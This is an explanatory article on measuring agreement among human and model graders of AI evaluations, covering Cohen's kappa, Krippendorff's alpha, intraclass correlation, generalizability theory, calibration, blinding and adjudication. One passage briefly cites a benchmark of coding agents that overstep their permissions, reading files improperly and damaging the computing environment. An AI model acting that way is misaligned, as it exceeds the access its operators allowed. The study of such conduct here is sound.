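# Consistency and dispute procedures for ratings of AI model evaluations

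## What does it mean for ratings to be consistent, and how is consistency measured?

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator gives it a set of tasks, and a person or a model marks its output against a marking scheme. The marks add up to a score, usually a percentage or an average on a scale. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and some safety decisions depend on them. These uses make little sense unless a second person who repeated the marking would get roughly the same score. Statisticians developed ways to measure this agreement long before language models existed, mostly for school exams, medical diagnosis and the coding of texts, and AI evaluators use these methods almost unchanged. AI evaluation differs in that a model can take the same test many times with no memory of earlier attempts, and the marker is often a model.

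### From a prompt to a score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the parts of an evaluation with an invented coding task, in which a model must repair a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. That task is one item. The model attempts it through a harness, which consists of software, prompts, tools and limits. The harness provides the task description, opens the files and lets the model run programs. When the model stops, the output is the altered code and the record of how the model produced it.

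A grader is anything that marks an output, and this item has several. Two small test programs check that the repaired system rejects an empty password and a missing one. These tests are the answer key, the reference for marking the output; on a multiple-choice item, the key would be a single letter. A language model, called a model judge, also reads the code and marks its quality using a rubric, a set of written criteria. Other programs scan the code for common faults and check that the security log recorded a blocked attempt. A rule then combines the separate marks into one. It may require the output to pass every grader, or it may add up weighted marks and compare the total with a threshold. The score is the average of the combined marks over all items.

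Test programs are fast and repeatable but may fail a correct solution that takes an unexpected form. Model judges handle varied solutions better, but their scores are less consistent. Evaluators usually check both against human experts, who are slow and expensive and also disagree with one another. By Anthropic's standard, two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a good item.

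### Four reasons why a score can change

Suppose the item passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday. The model may have written different code, since language models choose their words partly at random and a small early difference can grow over a long task. If the code is the same, the model judge may have marked it more harshly the second time, or the evaluator may have switched to a newer judge. Someone may also have corrected a faulty test, so that the same code gets a different mark from the same graders.

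An evaluator who has kept Monday's outputs can tell these apart. In a regrade, a grader marks the same stored outputs again, while in a rerun the model produces new outputs on the same items and the grader marks those. Regrading Monday's outputs with Monday's grader and answer key isolates the grader's own inconsistency. Repeating the regrade with the new judge, and then with the corrected key, shows how each replacement changed the score. Only a rerun includes the model's variation, and it includes the grader's as well.

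If a model solves an item in 80% of its attempts and a grader gives the wrong mark at random 5% of the time, two complete runs will disagree on that item about 35% of the time. The evaluator can't tell from the two marks how much of this disagreement comes from the grader. Two regrades of one stored output would disagree only about 9.5% of the time, so most of the disagreement between runs comes from the model. Traditional terminology obscures this distinction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, classifies both rerunning the model and regrading its output as "test–retest" and notes that the resulting correlation combines every source of change into one number.

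Measuring consistency also requires that the judge actually grade the output again each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had several model judges grade the same outputs three times each, and at first found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments were identical, character for character. This figure overstated the judges' consistency, because the service that relayed the requests had stored the first reply and was sending it back.

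### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same thing agree, while validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable even though its readings are wrong.

Graders can fail in the same way. Suppose a model judge compares two answers and always prefers whichever comes first. Regrading the same pairs in the same order will always show 100% agreement, but if the better answer comes first half the time, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Repeating the procedure can't expose this fault, but swapping the order of the answers does, because the judge then picks the other answer in every pair. Milder versions of this bias exist in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes,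 2026) tested 21 model judges and found that the most repeatable, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, while one of the two positions won about 69% of its comparisons.

Repeating the grading cannot reveal an error of this kind, because the error is the same each time. Agreement between two graders does not rule it out either, since both may share the bias. A grader whose marks are mostly noise cannot be valid, but a consistent grader may still be invalid.

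Validity and reliability are often confused because the same statistics measure both. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the usual convention, under which agreement between a rater and a trusted reference, or gold standard, counts as validity, and agreement between two raters counts as reliability. A reader told that "the judge reached an agreement of 0.8" therefore needs to know with whom. Agreement with a panel of experts is evidence about whether the judge was right, to the extent that the experts can be trusted, but agreement with a second model judge has no bearing on whether either was right.

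### Cohen's kappa, worked on 200 answers

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same mark. Its defect is that two graders who paid no attention at all would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that share:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

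Suppose two graders mark 200 answers as pass or fail, with these results:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 150 | 15 | 165 |
| Grader A fails | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

The two graders agree on 150 + 20 = 170 of the 200 answers, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 85%. The chance agreement, $p_e$, is how often they would agree if each kept the same overall pass rate but marked at random. Each passes 165 of 200 answers, or 82.5%. By chance, both would pass 0.825 × 0.825 = 68.1% of the answers and both would fail 0.175 × 0.175 = 3.1%, so $p_e$ is about 71%. Their agreement exceeds chance by about 14 percentage points out of a possible 29, which gives a kappa of 0.48.

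That figure comes from a sample, so it has sampling error. With 200 answers, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.65, which is wide enough to allow quite different conclusions about the graders.

In the table below, the number of disagreements stays at 30 and only the number of good answers changes. The last column shows the agreement on failures, which is the share of all fail marks, from either grader, that the other grader matched.

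| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Agreement on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85 | 30 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 | 85% |
| 150 | 20 | 30 | 85% | 71% | 0.48 | 57% |
| 170 | 0 | 30 | 85% | 86% | −0.08 | 0% |

The same 85% agreement yields a kappa of 0.70 when passes and failures are equally common, and a slightly negative kappa when the graders never agree on a failure. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which two vets examined the eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. On the left eyes they agreed 88% of the time, but kappa was 0.18 because they judged nearly every dog fit. When Kowalska and colleagues artificially balanced the counts of fit and unfit dogs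 but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

In many AI evaluations, one label is much more common than the others, so graders can often agree by chance. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and 94% were safe. Two graders who labeled responses "safe" at random at that rate would agree 89% of the time, so 90% agreement between safety graders is by itself almost no evidence that they are consistent. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compared model judges with human annotators. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but −0.01 on damage to the computing environment, a violation that agents hardly ever commit in some of the task types. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree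 Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports high raw agreement alongside coefficients at or below zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, includes a milder case, a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Researchers disagree about which figure to report. Norman and colleagues want kappa, or a similar chance-corrected figure, as the headline number for any model judge. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design. It instead uses the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which equals $2p_o - 1$, and Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement does not rise sharply when one mark dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* also favours AC1 when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. On the 200 answers above, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is about 0.79.

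Alternatives to kappa solve less than they appear to. PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information, and it gives 0.70 to all three rows of the table, including the row in which the graders never recognised the same failure. The low kappa in that row is a fair warning, though not proof that the graders are careless. It reflects how little evidence a set with almost no failures can offer that graders are able to spot them, which is the purpose of a safety evaluation. Kowalska and colleagues use the alternative indices to help interpret kappa, not to replace it, and recommend reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately. For the dogs, agreement was 94% on "fit" and 22% on "unfit", which is more informative than any single coefficient. An evaluator who publishes the four counts lets readers compute any of these measures. One who can choose the validation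 set would do better still to include more failures, though the resulting kappa would describe the enriched set.

Verbal labels for kappa deserve little trust because their cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. On one widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but other scales draw the lines elsewhere. Comparing kappas between evaluations with different pass rates is even less reliable. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 for MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common labels, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. Most of the gap probably arises because the 85% excludes comparisons that people called ties, so the two figures are poor evidence of how much chance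 inflates agreement.

### More graders, missing marks and marks on a scale

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders using unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more graders and suits evaluations in which every item receives the same number of marks, though not necessarily from the same people. It uses the share of grader pairs who agree on each item, averaged across items. If two graders pass an answer and a third fails it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item contributes one third. The correction for chance depends on how common each category is across all marks, so a dominant category lowers Fleiss' kappa, as it does Cohen's. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which extends the measure to answers that belong in more than one category, recommends computing each category's contribution separately, because a respectable total can hide a category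 on which the graders hardly agree.

Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when some marks are missing or when the marks have an order. Its formula counts disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect if chance had dealt out the marks. The evaluator decides how much each disagreement costs. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a 1 against a 2 costs 1 and a 1 against a 5 costs 16, whereas plain kappa would treat the two cases alike. (Weighted kappa does the same for exactly two graders.) By convention 0.80 is the mark of good reliability. *RECOM* (2026), a study of automatically graded answers to Reddit questions, had three model judges score the same 10,000 items and obtained 0.898 for relevance and 0.853 for faithfulness. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also used three model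 judges and got as low as 0.42 on one of its measures. There the judges' rankings of the outputs agreed about as poorly as their scores did, so the trouble was not simply that one judge was stricter than another. All of these figures describe judges agreeing with judges, and high ones are compatible with a shared mistake.

For marks that behave like measurements, such as scores from 0 to 100 or averages over several criteria, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the things marked. Different versions of it can give different results on the same data. Suppose grader A gives five answers the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and grader B gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ordinary correlation is 1, and so is the intraclass correlation for "consistency", which ignores a constant difference in strictness. The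 version for "absolute agreement" takes that difference into account and is 0.83. The consistency version is adequate for a leaderboard on which every model faces the same graders, but a rule that a model must score at least 4 requires the absolute-agreement version. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates the extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions, specifies the two-way random-effects, absolute-agreement, single-measures version, and more papers should state their choice this fully. "Two-way random-effects" means that the items and the graders both stand for larger populations, and "single-measures" means that the figure describes one grader rather than the average of a panel.

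In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, differences in practitioners' strictness accounted for 27–33% of the variance in their ratings. *L2-Bench* takes the remaining 67–73% as evidence that the practitioners tracked a common standard of quality. That inference is weak because the remainder includes both real differences between items and error, and the split does not show how much comes from each.

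### What averaging buys

If one grader is too noisy, the standard remedy is to average several. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain. Where a single grader has reliability $\rho$, the average of $K$ comparable graders has

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.5 and three graders, the reliability of the average mark is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A reliability of 0.5 means that half the variance in marks reflects the answers and half is error. Averaging three graders leaves the variance from the answers unchanged and cuts the error variance to a third, so the share that reflects the answers becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.167) = 0.75. Each additional grader helps less, and reaching 0.9 would take nine graders.

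The formula also applies to items. A 50-item benchmark with reliability 0.80 should reach 0.89 at 100 items and 0.94 at 200. Reliability also determines the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's example, the scores of different models have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, so the standard error is about 1.6 points and a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points either side of each model's score. The gap between two such models would have to be about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise, if their errors are independent. Leaderboards with a dozen models within that range are common.

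All of this assumes that the graders make independent errors. If half of each grader's error is a bias that all the graders share, such as a weakness for confident prose, their agreement will be 0.75 when the true figure is 0.5. Spearman–Brown will then predict a reliability of 0.90 for a panel of three, although only 60% of the variance in the panel's average would reflect the quality of the answers. Model judges are at particular risk because many of them come from the same few companies. In one of Anand's tests, with five openly available models, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, which means that a panel from one vendor provides fewer independent ratings than its size suggests.

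### Where repetition pays

The coefficients so far combine all error into one quantity. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing, separates error by source. An evaluator first runs a pilot, called a G-study, in which several graders mark several models on the same items more than once. Analysis of variance then divides the variation in marks among models, items, graders, repetitions, and the interactions between them. The model-by-item interaction covers cases where a model is unusually good at particular questions, and the model-by-grader interaction covers cases where a grader favors particular models. In a second step, the D-study, the evaluator uses these components of variation to calculate how reliable any other design would be.

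A study of essay scoring, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), shows the scale of a typical pilot in education: 30 writers, two kinds of task with two prompts each, two human raters and seven AI raters, with separate analyses for the humans and the machines. In AI evaluation the model takes the writer's place. When the purpose is to compare models, the error variance is

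$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mg}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mig}}{n_i n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_i n_g n_r}$$

for $n_i$ items, $n_g$ graders and $n_r$ regrades by each grader, where $m$, $i$ and $g$ stand for model, item and grader and $e$ for what is left over. The reliability, now under the name of generalizability coefficient, is $\sigma^2_m / (\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{\text{error}})$. A grader who is equally harsh to everyone does not appear in the formula, since harshness of that sort lowers all the scores and leaves the ranking alone. It would count if the purpose were to state a model's absolute level.

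This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula guides a budget. The variance between models is 4, the model-by-item component is 30, the model-by-grader component is 1, the three-way component is 20 and the remainder is 40.

| Design | Marks per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 grader, marked once | 100 | 0.68 |
| 100 items, 1 grader, marked twice | 200 | 0.70 |
| 200 items, 1 grader, marked once | 200 | 0.73 |
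| 100 items, 2 graders, each marking once | 200 | 0.78 |

Adding a second grader is the most efficient way to raise reliability, even though the model-by-grader part is the smallest source of error. With one grader, adding items does not reduce that part, so reliability cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 even with infinitely many items.

Anand measured this ceiling on real benchmarks with 350,000 judgments. In the main design, up to nine model judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale of 0 to 5. Each system was a model with a particular prompt. With the six current-generation judges, the single-judge ceiling was 0.918 on Arena-Hard and 0.829 on AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks of open-ended requests, but 0.798 on MT-Bench. Reaching 0.8 on MT-Bench with 30 items would take five judges. Adding a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate to the panel lowered the MT-Bench ceiling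 to 0.600 and raised the number of judges needed to 25. A reliability figure therefore depends on both the benchmark and the set of judges, and is hard to interpret if the judges aren't named.

The scoring method mattered as much as the panel. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers, on matched material, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 at no extra cost per mark. Having judges pick the better of two answers raised the ceiling to about 0.99 in a smaller test, though judges then tended to favor the answer shown first. Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, below the 0.56 points that was the smallest difference one judge and 30 items could reliably detect, even with the benchmark's own instructions.

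The pilot has to include repetition because, with only one mark per model, item and grader, the three-way interaction can't be separated from the leftover noise. Anand's repetitions in the main design were regrades of the same answers, so the model-by-item part still included chance variation in each answer. Separating that variation from a model's lasting strengths on particular questions requires running the model on the same questions again.

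The best use of an evaluation budget differs widely between Messing's two main cases. In the first, three model judges rated 141 AILuminate responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the interactions of judges with items and with prompt wordings accounted for another 29%. Identical repeat calls contributed less than 0.5%. Going from one judge and one prompt wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The second case was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam marked with an answer key instead of judges. Differences between items within a subject made up 72% of the variance. Asking every question three times left an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on more questions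 and then on varied wordings.

That advice holds for an evaluator who wants to know how a model would do on questions like those in the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, calls this generalized accuracy and separates it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the given questions only. The choice of questions adds no error to a measurement of benchmark accuracy, so the only error comes from the model's inconsistency between runs. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An average score doesn't show whether results vary more between questions or between runs. A group of models scored roughly 83% on both word problems about small tables and logic puzzles, but they more often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question on the puzzles, so extra runs help more there and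 extra questions help more on the table problems.

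## How are human graders kept consistent?

Human graders mark the outputs that no program can check, such as a legal memo or a reply to a worried patient. To keep the graders consistent, evaluators write a rubric, train the graders on shared examples, hide which model produced each output, and have several graders mark it separately. They then measure agreement, resolve disagreements, and check that standards haven't shifted during the work. The effects of some of these steps have been measured, while the case for others rests mostly on common sense.

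### The rubric and the scale

Graders agree far more about facts than about merit. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, has a rubric that checks whether a computed value falls within a tolerance, whether a document contains a required field, and whether it follows a formatting rule. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict on these factual checks 99.8% of the time. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), experts instead rated steps in chemical recipes for feasibility, strategic value, elegance and overall merit. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest for strategic value, at 0.24, and was only 0.13 for elegance. This comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the *MKA* experts saw a filtered set of criteria. Relying on factual checks also reduces validity, because a report can pass all of them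 and still be badly argued.

To write good checks, the evaluator has to anticipate the answers. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, the official markers are called coordinators. One of them, who blogs as vEnhance, says that every coordinator first tries the problem, and then the group works through the possible solutions. They write the marking scheme before seeing any student's paper, and on one problem the first draft took nearly a whole day. AI evaluators can anticipate answers more easily because they can collect sample outputs from several models before finalizing the rubric.

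The evaluator must also choose a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the students' average score with the models' using the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation.

| Scale | Reliability of the students' average | Agreement between students and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
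|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but its lead of 0.853 to 0.840 is tiny for 150 items. The order also changed between benchmarks, with 0–10 best on MT-Bench and 0–100 best on a test of sentence similarity. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so the 0–5 scale was not coarser than the others and the study did not test whether fewer steps are better. The safer lesson is to pick one scale and keep it, because scores from different scales are not interchangeable.

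On any scale, graders need to know what separates each level from the next. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-generated legal answers, two annotators and a model judge each rated 120 answers from 1 to 5. The annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other, but they gave a 5 to every answer the judge rated 4. Merging the two levels raised exact agreement with the judge to 86% and changed no pass or fail decision. If a distinction doesn't affect any decision, the evaluator can drop it to remove a source of disagreement.

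### Practice on shared examples

In grader calibration, graders mark the same examples, compare marks and discuss the differences until they apply the rubric alike. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports how often two annotators agreed before and after discussing their categories. They were classifying the results of an analysis that traces a language model's mistakes back to parts of its input. On failures from a coding benchmark, they agreed on 47.4% of 19 cases before the discussion and 88.2% of 34 cases afterwards. The 95% confidence intervals (27–68% and 73–95%) do not overlap, so the improvement is probably real, but there was no comparison pair who practised without discussion.

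Higher agreement after a discussion can also mean that one annotator gave in to the other. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators coded a calibration set, attended a workshop on their disagreements and then coded independently again. Three experts coded the same items to provide a gold standard, so the researchers could see whether each annotator had moved toward the experts or only toward the group. A second round is more convincing when it uses new items, because graders may remember what they agreed on for the old ones.

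The rubric should stay fixed once calibration ends, because otherwise early and late marks mean different things. The raters in *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of AI-generated scenarios about policy risks, drafted their codebook together, calibrated over three rounds and then froze it. They reached a kappa of 0.83 on 200 written responses. One of them had turned the codebook into a prompt for a language model, and the model agreed with that rater at 0.91 and with the other at 0.80. The intervals overlap, but one would expect the model to agree more with the rater who wrote its prompt.

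### Hiding the model's name and the other marks

Graders who know which model they are rating may be influenced by its reputation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models after seeing a landing page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had seen the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the deflated one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the description had made no difference to the quality of the finished work. The participants were ordinary users giving an overall impression, and trained graders with a rubric may be less suggestible. Still, hiding the model's identity from graders is so easy that even a small effect justifies it.

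Graders can sometimes identify a model even when its name has been removed. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare unlabelled work by AI models and human experts. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style, and they concede that graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Rewriting everything in one style would have removed these clues, but style and formatting were part of what the experts were judging. An easy check is to have graders guess the model after they have marked the work, since accuracy well above chance shows that the blinding failed.

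Graders should not see one another's marks either. If the second grader adjusts a mark toward the first grader's, agreement rises with no gain in accuracy, and the average of the two marks holds little more information than one. The annotators for *GANDR* used an interface that hid both the system's identity and the model judge's score.

### More than one mark per output

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) show why a single expert's rating is often not enough. Language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers, and three raters from a trained pool of four scored each of 60 interpretations from 1 to 5. The reliability of a single rating was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. Averaging three ratings raised it to 0.782 for accuracy and 0.744 for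 the other two. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take ten raters for the average rating of nuance to reach a reliability of 0.9.

Even these figures may be too high. Han and colleagues used the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, which suits studies where the same raters mark everything. Their raters rotated, so an interpretation's average depended partly on how strict its three raters were. The rubric may also have added noise. It describes marks of 1 and 2 together and marks of 4 and 5 together, so each rater had to decide what separates a 4 from a 5.

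In the grading-scale study, the average of all twelve students' ratings had a reliability of 0.957. The reliability of a single student's ratings, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula, is about 0.65 overall and only about 0.43 on the open-ended items from MT-Bench.

Ratings can still support a conclusion about averages when the raters hardly agree on single outputs. The chemistry raters had an alpha below 0.25, yet leaving out any one of them changed none of the four comparisons between the planning system's steps and published ones by more than 0.068. The published steps still scored higher on strategic value every time. On every criterion, though, at least one rater's scores went against the pooled result, so a study with one expert could have reached the opposite conclusion.

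Cost limits how many experts can grade each output. For GDPval's main results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output. That made 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour on average.

### What GDPval and HealthBench measured

GDPval's agreement measure gives a score of 1 when an expert prefers the model's work, 0 when the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$, agreement is the average of

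$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a win against a tie counts as half an agreement. By this measure the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Those figures look close, but chance alone would produce at least 50%. Above that floor the experts have 20.8 points and the automated grader 15.7, about three quarters as much. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

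Patwardhan and colleagues did not report a chance-corrected figure because, they say, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less applicable to ordered scores. The objection is fair for plain kappa but weak for alpha, which can handle ordered scores. The omission matters because agreement was highest for the weakest models. The researchers explain this by saying that experts could easily tell poor work from a professional's. But chance agreement also rises when the human wins nearly every comparison, and raw percentages can't separate the two effects.

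*MKA* used the same measure and got 99.8%. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks' results is probably because *MKA*'s experts gave a pass or fail on one narrow criterion at a time, while GDPval's experts chose between whole pieces of work.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, lies between them. Physicians decided whether a model's response met a written criterion, such as one about referring emergencies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce splits on about 35% of cases, so kappa is roughly 0.36. HealthBench's original paper, as Borgohain and Mariathas cite it,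 gives agreement between physicians as 55–75%. That range probably refers to macro F1, a statistic that weights "met" and "not met" equally and so falls when graders disagree about the rarer verdict.

Making the physicians equally strict would hardly reduce their disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as physicians' individual reactions to particular cases, plus chance. That overstates the disagreement, because their statistical model had no term for the response being graded, so the remainder must also include real differences between good and bad responses that physicians agreed on.

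### Settling the splits

An evaluator who needs one mark per output can have graders vote, but the result depends on the voting rule. Researchers commonly apply different rules to two collections of machine-written news summaries. A sentence in QAGS-C counts as faithful to the article if two of three experts accept it, while a summary in SummEval counts as faithful only if all three experts give it the top score. If three graders each accept a good output 80% of the time, independently, a majority will accept it 90% of the time, but all three will accept it only 51% of the time.

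With two possible verdicts, bringing in a third expert only when two graders disagree gives the same outcome as a majority vote of all three, but takes fewer marks. In the example above, the first two graders would split on 32% of outputs, so the average output would need 2.32 marks instead of 3. The outcomes match only if the third expert marks the output before seeing the other two marks. HealthBench shows why this step is needed, since 94% of its cases had exactly two physicians and a split between them has no majority.

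Discussion lets graders correct mistakes that a vote would leave in place. If only one of three graders notices an invented citation, the other two will outvote that grader, but in a discussion they can look at the citation and change their minds. However, discussion also lets the more senior or more stubborn grader prevail. Evaluators should therefore save the marks from before the discussion and compute agreement from those, since the discussion is designed to make the later marks agree.

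Olympiads use a fourth method, the negotiated mark. Under the regulations of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each country sends up to six contestants and a leader, who takes part in fixing their marks. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a post about the 2025 contest, explains that coordinators use a confidential marking scheme and input from the leaders, and keep marks consistent through discussion with other coordinators and the "problem captain" in charge of each problem. At the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), a sister contest, the leader and the coordinators sign an agreed score, according to EGMO's *appeal committee* document. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator and finally to an appeal committee.

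Negotiation brings in someone who has studied the script closely and can defend an unusual solution. But that person knows whose work it is and has a reason to challenge only the marks that are too low. If AI developers negotiated their models' marks this way, the corrections would mostly raise scores, so an evaluator would need someone else to challenge marks that are too high.

### Who marked the AI entries at the olympiad

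When AI companies tried the olympiad's problems with their models in 2025, the phrase "officially graded" became contentious. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs, while Google DeepMind reported that IMO coordinators had graded its system's proofs. *IMO 2025* (2025), a coordinator's blog post from that July, describes company representatives at the closing party carrying laptops and asking coordinators for marks on the spot, with no formal agreement governing AI participation. It calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is not the same as submitting work through the contest's own channels. The objection is sound whatever the quality of the proofs, because a quick opinion from one coordinator leaves out the discussion that makes olympiad marks comparable.

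By 2026, AI companies had a more regular route to official grading. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. One of the companies, Xiaohongshu, said that the organisers graded the solutions. Its model and Huawei's both scored full marks. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to four other models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that AI agents built on Claude marked those four entries and that only the two Chinese companies' results went through official grading. Much of the press treated the six perfect scores as equivalent, although they came from two marking procedures.

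### Adjudicators who saw the models' arguments

Adjudication can go wrong if the adjudicators see too much of how others judged the case. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash search the summaries in QAGS-C and SummEval for hallucinations, meaning statements that the source article does not support. Where the models and the dataset's label did not all agree, two of the study's authors decided the case. They did not see each other's decisions, but they saw the original label, each model's written reason and the exact phrase it had flagged. They reviewed all 41 disputed cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

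After this review, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. When both models contradicted the original label, the adjudicators sided with them 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that scores based on the original labels understate what the models can do. However, the original annotators had left only a label, while the models supplied an argument and a quotation. An adjudicator can anchor on the models' argument and look for reasons to accept it.

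The published percentages can be turned back into counts and sorted by the kind of challenge:

| A model's challenge to the original label | Upheld in QAGS-C | Upheld in SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| The summary contains a hallucination | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| The summary contains no hallucination | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |

The adjudicators rejected more than half of the challenges that cleared a summary, so they did not simply follow the models. They accepted nearly all of the accusations, which were the challenges that quoted a phrase. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would careful work, because a specific unsupported phrase is easy to verify and the original annotators may have missed it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group of adjudicators who saw only the article and the summary. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons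 may have influenced the adjudicators' decisions.

The tie-break adds a smaller problem. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label came from a vote among five labels: the original, the two models' and the two adjudicators'. The adjudicators' labels cancelled out, so the three labels that had caused the dispute decided the result. Whenever both models had disagreed with the original label, theirs became the final one. The effect was limited, because the adjudicators initially disagreed on only 5 cases in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval, and discussion may have settled most of those.

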